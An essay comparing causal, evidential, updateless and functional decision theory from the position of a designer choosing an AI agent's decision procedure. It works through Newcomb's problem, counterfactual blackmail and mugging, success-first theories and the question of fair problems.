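# Which decision theory a designer should use when choosing an AI's decision procedure

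## The designer's choice and the main decision theories

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what each option will lead to. Most of the literature is written from the position of someone who already faces a choice. A programmer who writes an AI agent's code has to settle how the agent will choose in every situation it meets, before any of those situations comes up. In the meantime, a trading partner or a blackmailer could get hold of the code, read it or run a copy to work out what the agent will do, and then decide what to offer or threaten.

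Much the same holds for a company that trains a neural network instead of writing rules by hand. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli note in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) that people rarely meet exact copies of themselves or oracles that predict their behaviour, whereas other agents can duplicate or inspect an AI system's source code or its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Here, the designer is whoever fixes an agent's way of choosing in advance, and the decision procedure is the process the agent then uses to make its choices. The designer has to pick a decision procedure knowing that others may predict, copy or inspect the agent.

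The main decision theories a designer could choose from all build on expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a ticket with a 10% chance of paying $500 has an expected value of $50. Decision theorists usually speak of utility, a measure of how much the agent wants an outcome. In the problems that follow, each dollar counts as one unit of utility.

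The probabilities of outcomes have to depend on the option being evaluated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass, and also if he is going to fail, and concludes that he should not study. He has overlooked that studying makes passing more likely. Everyone in the debate accepts this point. They disagree about what kind of dependence between choice and outcome should count, and the disagreement matters only where a choice is correlated with something it does not cause.

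An act is what the agent does on one occasion. A policy is a complete rule that gives an act for every observation the agent might make, so an agent with two possible observations and two possible acts has four policies. The prior is the probabilities someone holds before the observation. After the observation, they usually update, which means they drop the possibilities it rules out and rescale the probabilities of the rest. In the formulas, P is probability, U is utility, o ranges over the possible outcomes, x is what the agent has observed, and a is an act.

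### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, naming it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. An agent stands before two boxes. The small box visibly holds $1,000, and the large box is closed and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the large box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already examined the agent and put the million in the large box if and only if it predicted one-boxing. The predictor is right 99% of the time, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, and the agent knows all of this.

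*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) states three conditions that usually go unstated. The agent has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. The agent knows nothing about itself that gives it reason to think the 99% does not apply in its case. Only the money from this one round counts, so a reputation for one-boxing is worth nothing.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on its being done. For each act, the agent considers how good the news would be that it had done that act:

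EDT: choose the a that maximises Σ P(o | x, a) × U(o)

An agent that learns it has one-boxed should be 99% confident that the million is there, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. If it learns it has two-boxed, it should be only 1% confident that the million is there, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. Under EDT, the agent therefore takes only the large box. Barnett points out in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* that, with these sums of money, EDT favours one-boxing as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

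Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Evidence and causes can come apart in quite ordinary settings. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that it will land heads again, but the first toss does nothing to the second. Philosophers have written CDT down in several ways, which agree about Newcomb's problem. A convenient one borrows an operator from Judea Pearl's work on causal models:

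CDT: choose the a that maximises Σ P(o | x, do(a)) × U(o)

To evaluate do(a), we suppose that the act is set to a from outside. Everything the act causes changes to match, and everything else stays the same, including the contents of the large box, because the predictor set them earlier. If p is the agent's probability that the million is there, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever p is.

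A CDT agent that knows itself well enough to foresee that it will take both boxes puts p, the probability that the large box is full, at 0.01. It therefore values two-boxing at $11,000, the same figure as under EDT. The two theories disagree only about the value of one-boxing, which is $990,000 under EDT but $10,000 under CDT for this agent, because the large box is very probably empty and leaving the small one behind would not change that.

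Both camps agree that one-boxers usually leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000, and this is a good part of the argument for one-boxing. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor has arranged to reward an irrational choice, and that whatever the large box contains, the chooser gets $1,000 more by taking both. Neal notes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus, but thinks causal decision theory (CDT) gives the right answer throughout. If the predictor relies on statistical patterns, CDT still favours two-boxing. But Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the chooser's thoughts, and the chooser could not then tell whether it was the original or the simulation. Because a simulated chooser's decision causally affects whether the large box is filled, CDT would then favour one-boxing. Such a simulation of a human being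 is science fiction, but Barnett observes that near-perfect prediction of this kind is more plausible when the agent is an AI.

### Transparent Newcomb and the choice of a policy

In a variant, both boxes are transparent. Several versions exist, with different rules for the predictor. In the one used here, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if it predicts that the agent would leave the small box behind on seeing the large one full. The predictor is again 99% accurate.

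Suppose the agent looks and sees the million in the large box. If it updates on this observation, it is no longer uncertain about what the box contains, so its choice can't be evidence about that. Two-boxing brings $1,001,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000, so EDT now recommends taking both, as CDT does. But a predictor can easily foresee this, so agents of either kind will almost always find the large box empty, as Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) stress in *Functional Decision Theory*.

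The alternative is to evaluate whole policies by the prior, before either box is in view. There are four.

| On seeing the large box full | On seeing it empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| take the large box alone | take both | $990,010 |
| take the large box alone | take the large box alone | $990,000 |
| take both | take both | $11,000 |
| take both | take the large box alone | $10,010 |

In the top row, the predictor is right with probability 0.99, in which case the box is full and the agent collects $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 the predictor is wrong, the box is empty, and the agent takes $1,000 from the small box, which adds $10 to the expected payoff. In the third row, the agent collects $1,001,000 if the predictor is wrong, which has probability 0.01, and $1,000 otherwise.

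Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the view that an agent should follow the policy that is best by the beliefs it held before any observation. Write π for a policy and π(x) for the act that π gives after observation x:

UDT: find the π that maximises Σ P(o | π) × U(o); then, on observing x, do π(x)

The observation x does not appear among the probabilities. The agent uses it only to select which line of its policy to carry out. In transparent Newcomb, a UDT agent that sees the full box takes only that box and leaves behind a visible $1,000, because the top row requires it. One of the main disputes between the camps is whether this is admirable consistency or a refusal to look at the facts.

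Updateless decision theory began with Dai (2009), who in *Towards a New Decision Theory* asked the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code S and a string X of all its memories and sensory data, and to work out which string Y to output. Dai wrote that "Run S" is no answer, since the point is to find out what S should be. Dai proposed considering every program in which S appears and choosing the output with the best consequences across all of them, without explicitly updating on X. Dai later revised the scheme so that the agent optimises the entire mapping from inputs to outputs at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes the revised algorithm. Before any input arrives, the agent computes the expected utility of implementing each possible mapping and keeps the best one. When the input comes, the agent looks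 up the output that mapping returns, so it never needs to calculate an expected utility again.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma and functional decision theory

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the other player reasons exactly as the agent does. MacDermott and colleagues make the twin an agent with identical source code, which turns the thought experiment into a situation that a software company could easily set up.

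The payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation taking the place of the million dollars. According to CDT, the agent cannot affect what happens in the other room, so defecting is better by $1,000 however likely the twin is to cooperate. According to EDT, cooperating is strong evidence that the twin cooperates too, so the agent can expect $1,000,000 from cooperating and $1,000 from defecting. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems share more than their payoffs. One way to predict what someone will do is to build a replica, put it in the same situation and watch. A twin is such a replica, so its choice can serve as a prediction.

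Functional decision theory (FDT) starts from this thought. An FDT agent regards its choice as the output of a mathematical function, and it chooses the output that would be best given every place where someone or something computes or predicts that function. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, put the contrast with CDT this way: the agent considers which output of its decision function would give rise to the best outcome, instead of which physical action would. Write F for the agent's own decision function:

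FDT: choose the a that maximises Σ P(o | do(F(x) = a)) × U(o)

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea behind functional decision theory (FDT) with two calculators that are both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine one correctly showing a different sum while the other still shows 7336. Likewise, an FDT agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against a faithful copy never considers a case in which it defects and the copy cooperates. If its decision function F returned "defect", both players would defect, so it cooperates to avoid that. In Newcomb's problem, it supposes that the predictor's model of F changes along with F, and calculates an expected $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

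These figures match EDT's, but FDT does not count every correlation. If two calculators both happen to be pink, painting one green would leave the other pink. An FDT agent ignores correlations like this, which an EDT agent may count. The two theories also disagree in transparent Newcomb. An FDT agent does not update on seeing the full box. It intervenes on F(full), its function's output for that observation, and reasons that if F(full) were "take both", it would probably be looking at an empty box.

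The definition has a gap, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. F is a fixed function, so supposing that it returns a different output means supposing a mathematical falsehood. The formula works if someone supplies a graph showing how everything else would vary with F's output. Yudkowsky and Soares describe deriving such graphs from observation and experiment as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. UDT has the same problem when P(o | π) has to cover other programs that resemble the agent's own.

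MacDermott and colleagues separate two departures from CDT. One is choosing policies instead of acts, and the other is counting logical as well as causal dependence. In transparent Newcomb, refusing to condition on the observation is enough to produce one-boxing, so a version of CDT that picked policies without updating would one-box too. It would cooperate with a twin only if it took "changing my policy" to mean changing how the source code behaves wherever it runs, not just changing the compiled program on one machine. The version of UDT in Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) makes both departures, and so does FDT. The remaining difference is that the FDT formula selects an output for the observation at hand, while UDT selects the whole policy. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they prefer the policy version, and that the choice matters only in certain problems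 with several agents.

### Criterion and decision procedure

A programmer can use a formula like EDT's as a decision procedure by building it into a machine that takes in probabilities, computes the expected value of each act and carries out the act with the highest value. The formula can also serve as a criterion, a standard for which choices are rational, whether or not anyone decides by consulting it. In Newcomb's problem, an agent whose single rule is "take only the large box" meets EDT's criterion without using probabilities. The predictor treats this agent exactly like one that calculated the expected values, because only what the agent will take matters to the prediction.

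A designer has to choose both a criterion for comparing decision procedures and a procedure to install, and the two can come from different theories. Suppose the designer is a strict causal decision theorist who wants the agent to earn as much as possible, and the predictor will read the finished code. Writing the code then helps cause the prediction. If the designer installs a one-boxing procedure, the large box will be full with probability 0.99, and the expected earnings are $990,000. With a two-boxing procedure, they are $11,000. CDT therefore favours one-boxing code by $979,000 for the designer, though it favours two-boxing by $1,000 for an agent already in front of the boxes. These verdicts are consistent because the designer can influence the prediction, whereas the agent acts after it has been made.

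Soares and Fallenstein show that what CDT recommends to a designer can depend on when the designer chooses. In one example, a programmer writes an agent that will play a prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy of itself. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the lone cooperator gets 0. Before the copying, CDT favours cooperative code, which yields 2, over defecting code, which yields 1. But if the programmer can rewrite one of the two agents after the copying, CDT favours making it defect, because defection is worth 2p + 1 and cooperation only 2p, where p is the probability that the other agent cooperates. CDT's recommendation also changes with timing in a blackmail case. A researcher who has read a trading agent's code will release a virus, which would cost each side at least $150 million, only if confident that the agent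 would pay $100 million to stop it. CDT favours paying once the virus is out, but beforehand it favours building an agent that refuses.

Under EDT, the designer and the agent should also choose differently. In transparent Newcomb, an evidential decision theorist who writes the code in advance compares the rows of the table and installs an agent that takes only the large box, although under EDT an agent that already sees the million should take both. The agent that a causal decision theorist would build, called CDT's successor or "Son-of-CDT", also does not follow CDT in problems of this kind.

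Many causal decision theorists accept the split between the disposition it is rational to adopt and the act it is rational to perform. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rational person who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box, even though one-boxing may be irrational at the time of choice. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the correct theory to endorse its own use, so they count the split against CDT. It is disputed whether the distinction between criterion and procedure answers their objection.

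Barnett remarks that someone deciding what to program into an AI may dismiss a problem because the AI will never face it, whereas someone seeking a theory of ideal rationality may not. Yudkowsky and Soares show that CDT, EDT and FDT prescribe the same acts in a world without predictors or copies, where everything correlated with an agent's act is an effect of it. In such a world, the choice among them makes no difference to behaviour. How much the choice matters in practice therefore depends on how often the agent will deal with parties who know its code, and on what is at stake when it does.

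The designer's choice also depends on how a procedure's performance is measured. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that writers in this field often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining performance. Sjölander proposes imagining an intervention that makes an entire population follow a given theory, and scoring the theory by the result. This measure would give a designer a definite way to rank decision procedures. But it ranks them by the effects of imposing them, which is a causal standard, and a designer who starts from EDT or FDT has no obvious reason to accept it as neutral.

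## The case for building an agent that selects policies

An agent that waits for an observation, updates on it and picks the best act still has a policy, which consists of its responses to each observation it might make. An agent that searches all possible policies in advance can choose that same policy, and will reject it only for one with higher expected utility under its prior. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent selecting policies can always behave as if it conditioned on its observations, but that the reverse is not true.

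For a designer, this is a dominance argument. Judged by the prior, policy selection never does worse than updating and sometimes does better. (Whose prior that should be is a separate dispute.) To see when it does better, we can split a policy's expected value by observation:

V(π) = Σ P(x | π) × V(π, x)

The sum runs over the possible observations x. P(x | π) is the probability that an agent with policy π observes x, and V(π, x) is the expected utility of having policy π when x occurs. In most everyday decisions, an agent's policy doesn't affect what it observes, and once it has observed x, only its response to x matters. The best policy then consists of the best response to each observation, and an updating agent finds the same responses one at a time.

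A policy selector still uses evidence, because a policy specifies an action for each possible observation. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagines someone whose prior favoured avocado sandwiches over hummus, but who has since tasted both and prefers hummus. MacAskill argues that judging by the prior would mean choosing avocado, which he considers absurd. Abram Demski, who works on updateless decision theory (UDT), replied in a comment on the critique that the best policy by the prior is to take whichever sandwich one turns out to like. Someone following that policy would choose hummus after tasting both.

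The two kinds of agent choose differently when either condition fails. In transparent Newcomb, whether the agent sees a full box depends on what it would do if it saw one. In other problems, the payoff after one observation depends on what the agent would have done after a different one.

### Counterfactual blackmail

The blackmail case mentioned earlier, from Soares and Fallenstein, is like transparent Newcomb in this respect. The researcher can predict from the trading agent's code exactly what it will do, and releases the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay. The virus then lies dormant for a day, and will do at least $150 million of damage to each side unless the agent pays $100 million within that day.

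An agent that updates on the demand pays, whether it follows CDT or EDT, and the researcher can see in its code that it will. Judged in advance, the policy of paying loses $100 million and the policy of refusing loses nothing, because the researcher leaves alone any agent that would refuse.

The argument holds even if the predictor is imperfect. Suppose the researcher misreads refusers 1% of the time and releases the virus against them, causing exactly $150 million in damage. Refusing then has an expected cost of $1.5 million, against $100 million for paying, and it stays the better policy until the error rate reaches two thirds. But a policy selector that the researcher misreads must still refuse, although it can predict that refusing will lose $150 million and paying would lose only $100 million.

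Soares and Fallenstein accept that it may seem strange for an agent to disregard what it plainly sees. They explain that the researcher decides what to do by predicting how the agent would respond to seeing the virus. The agent therefore acts as if it couldn't tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only part of the researcher's prediction.

They also note that even a CDT agent, if it learned that its code was about to be stolen, would pay for a binding commitment not to give in, up to $100 million in this example. A policy selector acts from the start as if it had already made every such commitment, so it doesn't need to pay or be warned. Barnett proposes a policy-selecting version of CDT on similar grounds, and argues that not conditioning on observations becomes a virtue when an agent has to give others assurances they can rely on.

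### Counterfactual mugging

In the blackmail case, an agent with the right policy will probably never have to carry out the unpleasant part of that policy. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, devised a problem where the agent has to do so half the time. Omega, an imaginary being that is perfectly honest and an excellent predictor, tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay the $100 on tails.

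Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and being one that refuses is worth nothing. After the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100 and brings nothing in return. The payoffs are the same in both calculations and only the weights have changed: an agent that updates on tails multiplies the $10,000 by zero. The result before the toss is also very robust, since paying is the better policy as long as the prior probability of heads is above about 1%.

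Nesov rules out the usual reasons for paying. The agent learns of the game only after the toss, so it could not have signed a contract beforehand. It will never meet Omega again. It also cannot justify paying by appealing to other branches of the universe where the coin came up heads, because Nesov stipulates that the coin is deterministic and lands tails in practically all of them. With these reasons excluded, an agent can pay only because of how it makes decisions.

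In the discussion under the post, one reader defended paying by describing a case in which Omega apologises to you because it would have given you $10,000 if it hadn't predicted that you would refuse to pay on tails. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, and the only way to be that sort of person is to pay when the coin lands tails. Another reader answered that Nesov describes a different situation, in which the coin has already landed tails and handing over $100 won't change that. Both readers have the facts right, but they disagree about whether an agent should give any weight to an outcome it knows did not happen.

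A symmetric variant is a harder case for those who defend refusing. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that pays in both cases always gains $9,900. A CDT agent that updates on the toss always refuses and gets nothing. If the coin lands heads, it reasons that the $10,000 depends on what it would have done on tails, which paying now cannot affect, and it reasons the same way on tails. The payer's advantage here doesn't depend on judging policies by the prior, because the payer finishes with more however the coin lands. This doesn't settle the original case, where an agent that pays on tails finishes with less than one that refuses.

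### The argument from success

The idea that a theory of rational choice should leave its followers well off is older than UDT. One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers with the question "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Greene (2018) observes in *Success-First Decision Theories* that this does not vindicate EDT, since EDT's followers also end up poor when the boxes are transparent. The taunt instead supports a theory whose followers do well whether the boxes are opaque or transparent. Greene calls such theories "success-first" and traces several attempts to develop one.

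David Gauthier argued in 1986 that a disposition to choose is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other. In Greene's reconstruction, if following a plan had the highest expected utility at some earlier time, the agent should now do what the plan requires. But Gauthier did not say which earlier time counts. In Newcomb's problem, the best plan is to one-box if the agent chooses it before the predictor acts, and to two-box if it chooses afterwards. Gauthier later retreated to a weaker rule, under which an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. Greene points out that this works for assurances but not for threats. In the blackmail case, once the virus is out, refusing as planned costs the agent $150 million, while an agent that had never made the plan would pay and lose only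 $100 million, so under the weaker rule the agent should not carry out its plan.

Edward McClennen evaluated plans at the moment when an agent actually resolves to follow one. His "resolute chooser" resolves to follow the plan it recognises as best, and later acts on that resolution even if another act has come to look better. McClennen wanted to make rationality "a positive capacity, not a liability", and his approach succeeds when the agent sees the problem coming. Nesov's agent does not see it coming, and neither does the usual chooser in Newcomb's problem, who learns of the prediction when the boxes are already on the table. A resolute chooser in that position takes both boxes because it has no earlier resolution to honour.

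Christopher Meacham removed the need for foresight. Under Meacham's "cohesive" decision theory (2010), an agent follows the strategy to which it would have bound itself, judged by its initial beliefs. A strategy here assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. Writing ic for the initial beliefs, w for a possible world and CS for a comprehensive strategy, the agent maximises

Σ ic(w : CS) × u(w)

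This is very close to the formula for UDT. The colon is deliberately neutral between a causal and an evidential reading. Greene argues that both readings fail. On the evidential reading, when a medical condition causes both a harmless habit and a disease, the theory wrongly tells people to give up the habit because it is evidence of the disease. On the causal reading, the best strategy for Newcomb's problem depends on whether the predictor has already acted. An agent stripped of all its evidence doesn't know the date, so it must assign a probability to the prediction still being in the future. With the standard payoffs and a near-perfect predictor, one-boxing is the better strategy if that probability exceeds 0.001, but Greene doubts that there is any fact about what the probability should be.

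A designer has less trouble here, because they generally know the date and often know whether anyone has predicted the agent yet. *Rationality and Success* (Greene 2013) defends inceptive maximisation, on which an agent acts on the plan that would have been best at the beginning. For an AI system, the beginning is a real event, and someone can choose the plan then.

Greene's later defence of success-first theories treats decision theory as an experimental science. As in a drug trial, the researcher varies one thing, the independent variable, holds the rest steady and sees what changes. The experiments are thought experiments, but the researcher still has to choose what to vary. In Newcomb's problem, if we vary the act and hold the prediction fixed, everyone who takes both boxes ends up $1,000 richer than they would have otherwise. If we instead vary the decision theory people use, and let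 the predictor predict each group accurately, one-boxers get $1 million and two-boxers get $1,000. Both results stay the same if the boxes are transparent. On Greene's account, then, a causal thinker can favour either choice, and the dispute is about which variable matters, not how to define expected utility.

Greene imagines a world in which the real chances match everything the agent believes about its situation, and works out how each theory's followers do there on average. The paper calls this an experimental resolution. It answers the objection that rationality concerns what an agent should do given its beliefs, and that no one can run an experiment on a set of beliefs. Theorists already imagine such a world without saying so. Nozick's original text describes only the chooser's confidence in the predictor, so anyone who says that one-boxers end up richer has assumed that the confidence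 is warranted.

Greene's willingness to judge rules by their results comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In Schelling's example, two people in separate rooms each name "heads" or "tails" and win a prize if they match. Under standard game theory, neither answer is better, so the players should pick at random, which wins half the time. Most people say "heads" and do much better. Schelling concluded that if players need some rule to beat chance, the best available rule is rational, whatever its rationale.

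Causal decision theorists can reply that rational choices sometimes leave people poorer. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz holds that when both boxes are transparent, taking both is rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000, and he grants that nearly everyone who irrationally takes one box leaves with a million. Greene rejects the stronger reply, mentioned earlier, that the predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor puts the million in the box for anyone it expects to one-box, whatever their reasons, and a predictor that rewarded irrationality itself would pose a different problem. But Greene also thinks that someone who identifies rational choice with the most effective act can accept that rational people will sometimes end up poorer. That position is consistent, and showing that one-boxers win more money does not refute it.

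It gives a designer little reason to install two-boxing, however. Greene notes that in some cases the prediction comes before the agent even exists, so nothing about the agent can influence it. An experiment on such a case would measure the effectiveness of an "agent generator", which Greene sets aside as a fascinating question but a different one from the rationality of the agents produced. A designer is an agent generator, and for a designer the results of installing one procedure or another are exactly what is at stake. (Whether results are a neutral measure is itself in dispute.)

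The gain depends on how much the procedure changes the prediction, which Sjölander calculates for Newcomb's problem. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT on a whole population raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. Two-boxers always get an extra $1,000, but their chance of receiving $1,000,000 is lower by Δ, so CDT does better only if Δ is below 0.001. The same threshold applies when CDT is compared with any other theory that always one-boxes. If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, the change of theory doesn't affect its prediction, so Δ is zero and two-boxers do better. If it reads the agent's code and is right 99% of the time, Δ is 0.98. The argument from success is therefore much stronger for a program that others can inspect than for a person whose choice is predicted from demographic data.

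### Demski's design stance

MacAskill objected that the claim "FDT gets the most utility" is ambiguous. It might refer to an agent's utility over its lifetime, its average utility over repeated plays of one problem, or its utility in worlds other than its own. In the comment thread, Demski replied that the claim has a clear meaning for UDT, which is that a UDT agent's policy has the highest expected utility according to the agent's own prior. Partly in answer to MacAskill's Bomb case, which a later section discusses, Demski added that no one should pose a decision problem without having in mind a well-defined way of putting agents into it.

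In a 2026 essay, Demski developed this rule into an approach called the design stance. Philosophers usually describe a decision problem by giving an agent's beliefs at one moment and the acts open to it, and then ask for the best advice. Demski calls this a decision point rather than a full decision problem. A decision procedure takes a decision point and returns an act. On the design stance, a decision problem is a function from decision procedures to worlds. It takes a procedure, runs it at one or more decision points, may add chance events, and produces a complete history of what happened. A procedure's score is the average utility of the histories it leads to.

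Counterfactual mugging is easy to write as a program that scores a decision procedure. The program tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the program calls the procedure with the input "tails, and Omega wants $100" and subtracts $100 if the answer is "pay". If it lands heads, the program calls the procedure with the same input and adds $10,000 if the answer is "pay". Any procedure can be scored this way. It will average $4,950 if it answers "pay" and $0 if it doesn't. The decision after tails is only part of the problem, so the score has to include what happens on heads.

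On this view, a designer may count a failure against a procedure only if an agent using that procedure could face the problem as described. This condition can fail in the "smoking lesion", a standard medical case in which a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. The agent is supposed to believe that its smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Suppose that the agent runs CDT, knows it, and knows that CDT agents in this situation always smoke. Its own smoking is then no evidence about whether it has the lesion, even if other people who smoke are more likely to have it. The agent therefore cannot both have an accurate view of itself and hold the belief that the problem requires. Demski generally counts such a mismatch in a procedure's favour, because the supposed failure can never occur.

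Making this precise requires defining when the beliefs supplied to the agent count as accurate. Demski gives two definitions, and they favour different agents.

A problem is *observation-calibrated* for a procedure if, whenever it calls the procedure with an observation, it supplies beliefs that match the true probabilities among the histories in which the agent really makes that observation. Counterfactual mugging, as just described, is observation-calibrated. When the coin lands heads, Omega makes its prediction by calling the procedure with the information that the coin landed tails. That information is false on that occasion, but the coin did land tails in every history in which the agent really sees tails.

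A problem is *subjective-state-calibrated* if the agent's beliefs match the frequencies over all the times its decision procedure is in the same state of belief, including times that occur only inside a prediction. The same version fails this test because half of the calls with the input "tails" come when the coin has landed heads, so an agent that is certain of tails is wrong half the time. To make the problem calibrated, Omega must tell the agent only that the coin appears to have landed tails, and the agent must assign probability 0.5 to being in a prediction that Omega is making after heads.

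An updating agent does worse than a UDT agent in the first version, but not in the repaired one. In the first, the updating agent is sure of tails, sees no benefit in paying and averages $0, while the UDT agent pays and averages $4,950. In the repaired version, an updating agent that cares about the real payout reasons that paying has a 0.5 probability of bringing in $10,000 and a 0.5 probability of losing $100. Paying is worth $4,950 on average, so the agent pays, even under CDT. If its beliefs allow for the prediction, it doesn't need to be updateless. Neal's argument that CDT favours one-boxing when the chooser might be a simulation works in the same way.

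Much of the case for UDT therefore depends on whether a predictor may consult an imagined agent that is certain of something false. Demski leans towards observation calibration because it seems more general, allowing such predictors where the stricter condition excludes them. The stricter condition also needs a rule for how an agent should divide its confidence between being real and being imagined, and philosophers disagree about such rules. Oddly, it also implies that a simulation Omega runs and then ignores can change what the agent ought to believe. Still, Demski thinks each condition gets something right, and is open to their turning out equally expressive.

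The philosopher David Lewis rejected any such requirement. He agreed that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge might never face a Newcomb problem, but he wanted decision theory to guide partly rational agents as well. Demski replies that this aim makes sense for someone giving advice, but that a designer does not introduce flaws on purpose. That reply is more convincing for an agent written by hand than for a trained one, because the designer of a trained agent may be unable to ensure that it knows how it decides. Demski concedes that calibration is an idealisation and that a fuller theory would have to explain how agents learn about themselves.

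Another argument starts from what makes something an agent. From the outside, an animal or a machine counts as one agent because its parts and choices serve a shared purpose. A CDT agent that would pay to restrict its later choices before someone steals its code is in conflict with its later self, which would remove the restriction if it could. Demski takes this kind of conflict as a sign that the advice behind it is bad. But the argument still allows some updating. An agent that cares only about the world it is in, and treats the coin's result as evidence about which world that is, can refuse Omega without working against itself.

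### Fair problems

No decision procedure does best in every conceivable world. Supporters of policy selection therefore restrict their claim to what Yudkowsky and Soares call fair problems, in which outcomes depend only on what the agent does, or would do, and not on how it decides. Greene calls the same restriction "theory-extensionality". Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor looks only for one-boxing, whereas a demon that kills everyone who follows CDT is responding to how they decide. Greene compares counting such a demon against CDT to rejecting a flu treatment because someone poisoned every patient who received it.

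Critics doubt that it is legitimate to compare theories only on fair problems. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) points out that academic philosophers will think you silly if you adopt FDT, and that adopting it wouldn't leave you better off under a government that tortured anyone who thought it correct. A reader replied that for any theory, one can construct a world that enriches everyone except that theory's followers, so these cases can't help us choose between theories. MacAskill also objects to the restriction. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they cannot define the class of fair problems, and he thinks it is a weak argument for a theory that it wins within a class no one has defined or shown to be important.

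Fairness is hard to define. Suppose a game fines anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of one particular FDT agent. The game looks fair because the fine depends only on choices, but the copied agent can never avoid the fine, while other agents can. Demski's framework gives a partial definition by limiting what a decision problem can do. The problem may call the agent's decision procedure any number of times, with any inputs, but it may not read the procedure's source code.

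This also helps with a puzzle from the discussion of Nesov's post. A reader invented No-mega, which never asks for anything and gives $10,000 to whoever would have refused Omega. No-mega responds only to what the agent would do, so a designer can treat the two beings as parts of one larger problem, even though No-mega may seem as unfair as the demon. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is the better policy if p is below about 33%. A policy selector with the right probabilities will make the better choice in either case.

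The dominance argument fails without the restriction, because a policy selector that adopts the updating agent's policy is sure to get the same results only if the rest of the world responds to the policy alone. A trading partner that reads an AI system's code might refuse to deal with any agent that disregards its observations, even one that would behave impeccably in every trade. The updating agent would then get the deal and the policy selector would not, even though both follow the same policy. The policy selector may also do worse because searching through all its policies can take far more time and energy than considering only the acts currently available. MacAskill expects that the best procedure to code into an AI will be messier than CDT, EDT or FDT, and will depend on particular facts about the world and on the computing power available.

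Most parties who inspect an agent's code do so to find out what the agent will do. A blackmailer, for example, wants to know whether the agent will pay and doesn't care how it decides. If the agent will mainly meet parties like this, the fairness restriction is a reasonable approximation and the dominance argument applies. If regulators, customers or rival systems will also judge the agent by its reasoning, the designer has to weigh their reactions against the gains from policy selection.

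## The case for a designer who counts only causal effects

A designer can follow CDT and still want an agent that takes one box and refuses blackmail, because the code's effects include how other people react to it. In Newcomb's problem, the procedure CDT recommends to the designer depends on whether the predictor has already scanned the agent.

If the predictor has not yet scanned the code, installing one-boxing code causes expected earnings of $990,000 and installing two-boxing code causes $11,000, as we saw earlier. Now suppose the predictor scanned an earlier version last week and has already filled the large box or left it empty. New code can change only which boxes the agent takes, so installing one-boxing code earns the agent $1,000 less than installing two-boxing code.

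A designer who doesn't know whether the scan has happened can assign a probability q that it is still to come. One-boxing code gains $979,000 with probability q and loses $1,000 with probability 1 − q, so it is better if q is above 1/980, or slightly more than one in a thousand. This agrees with Sjölander's threshold for whole populations, since the choice of code shifts the prediction by 0.98q on average and that shift has to exceed 0.001. A strict causal decision theorist will therefore install one-boxing code unless they are nearly certain that the scan has already happened.

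### The successor of CDT

The same reasoning can select a policy for every situation the agent might meet. Let t be the moment when the designer installs the code, and let P_t be the designer's probabilities at that moment:

Successor of CDT: find the π that maximises Σ P_t(o | do(code at t = π)) × U(o); then, on observing x, do π(x)

This is the UDT formula with an intervention on the code in place of ordinary conditioning. Anything the code causes, including later scans and copies of it, varies with π. Everything else stays fixed, even a prediction that matches the code perfectly, if the code did not influence it.

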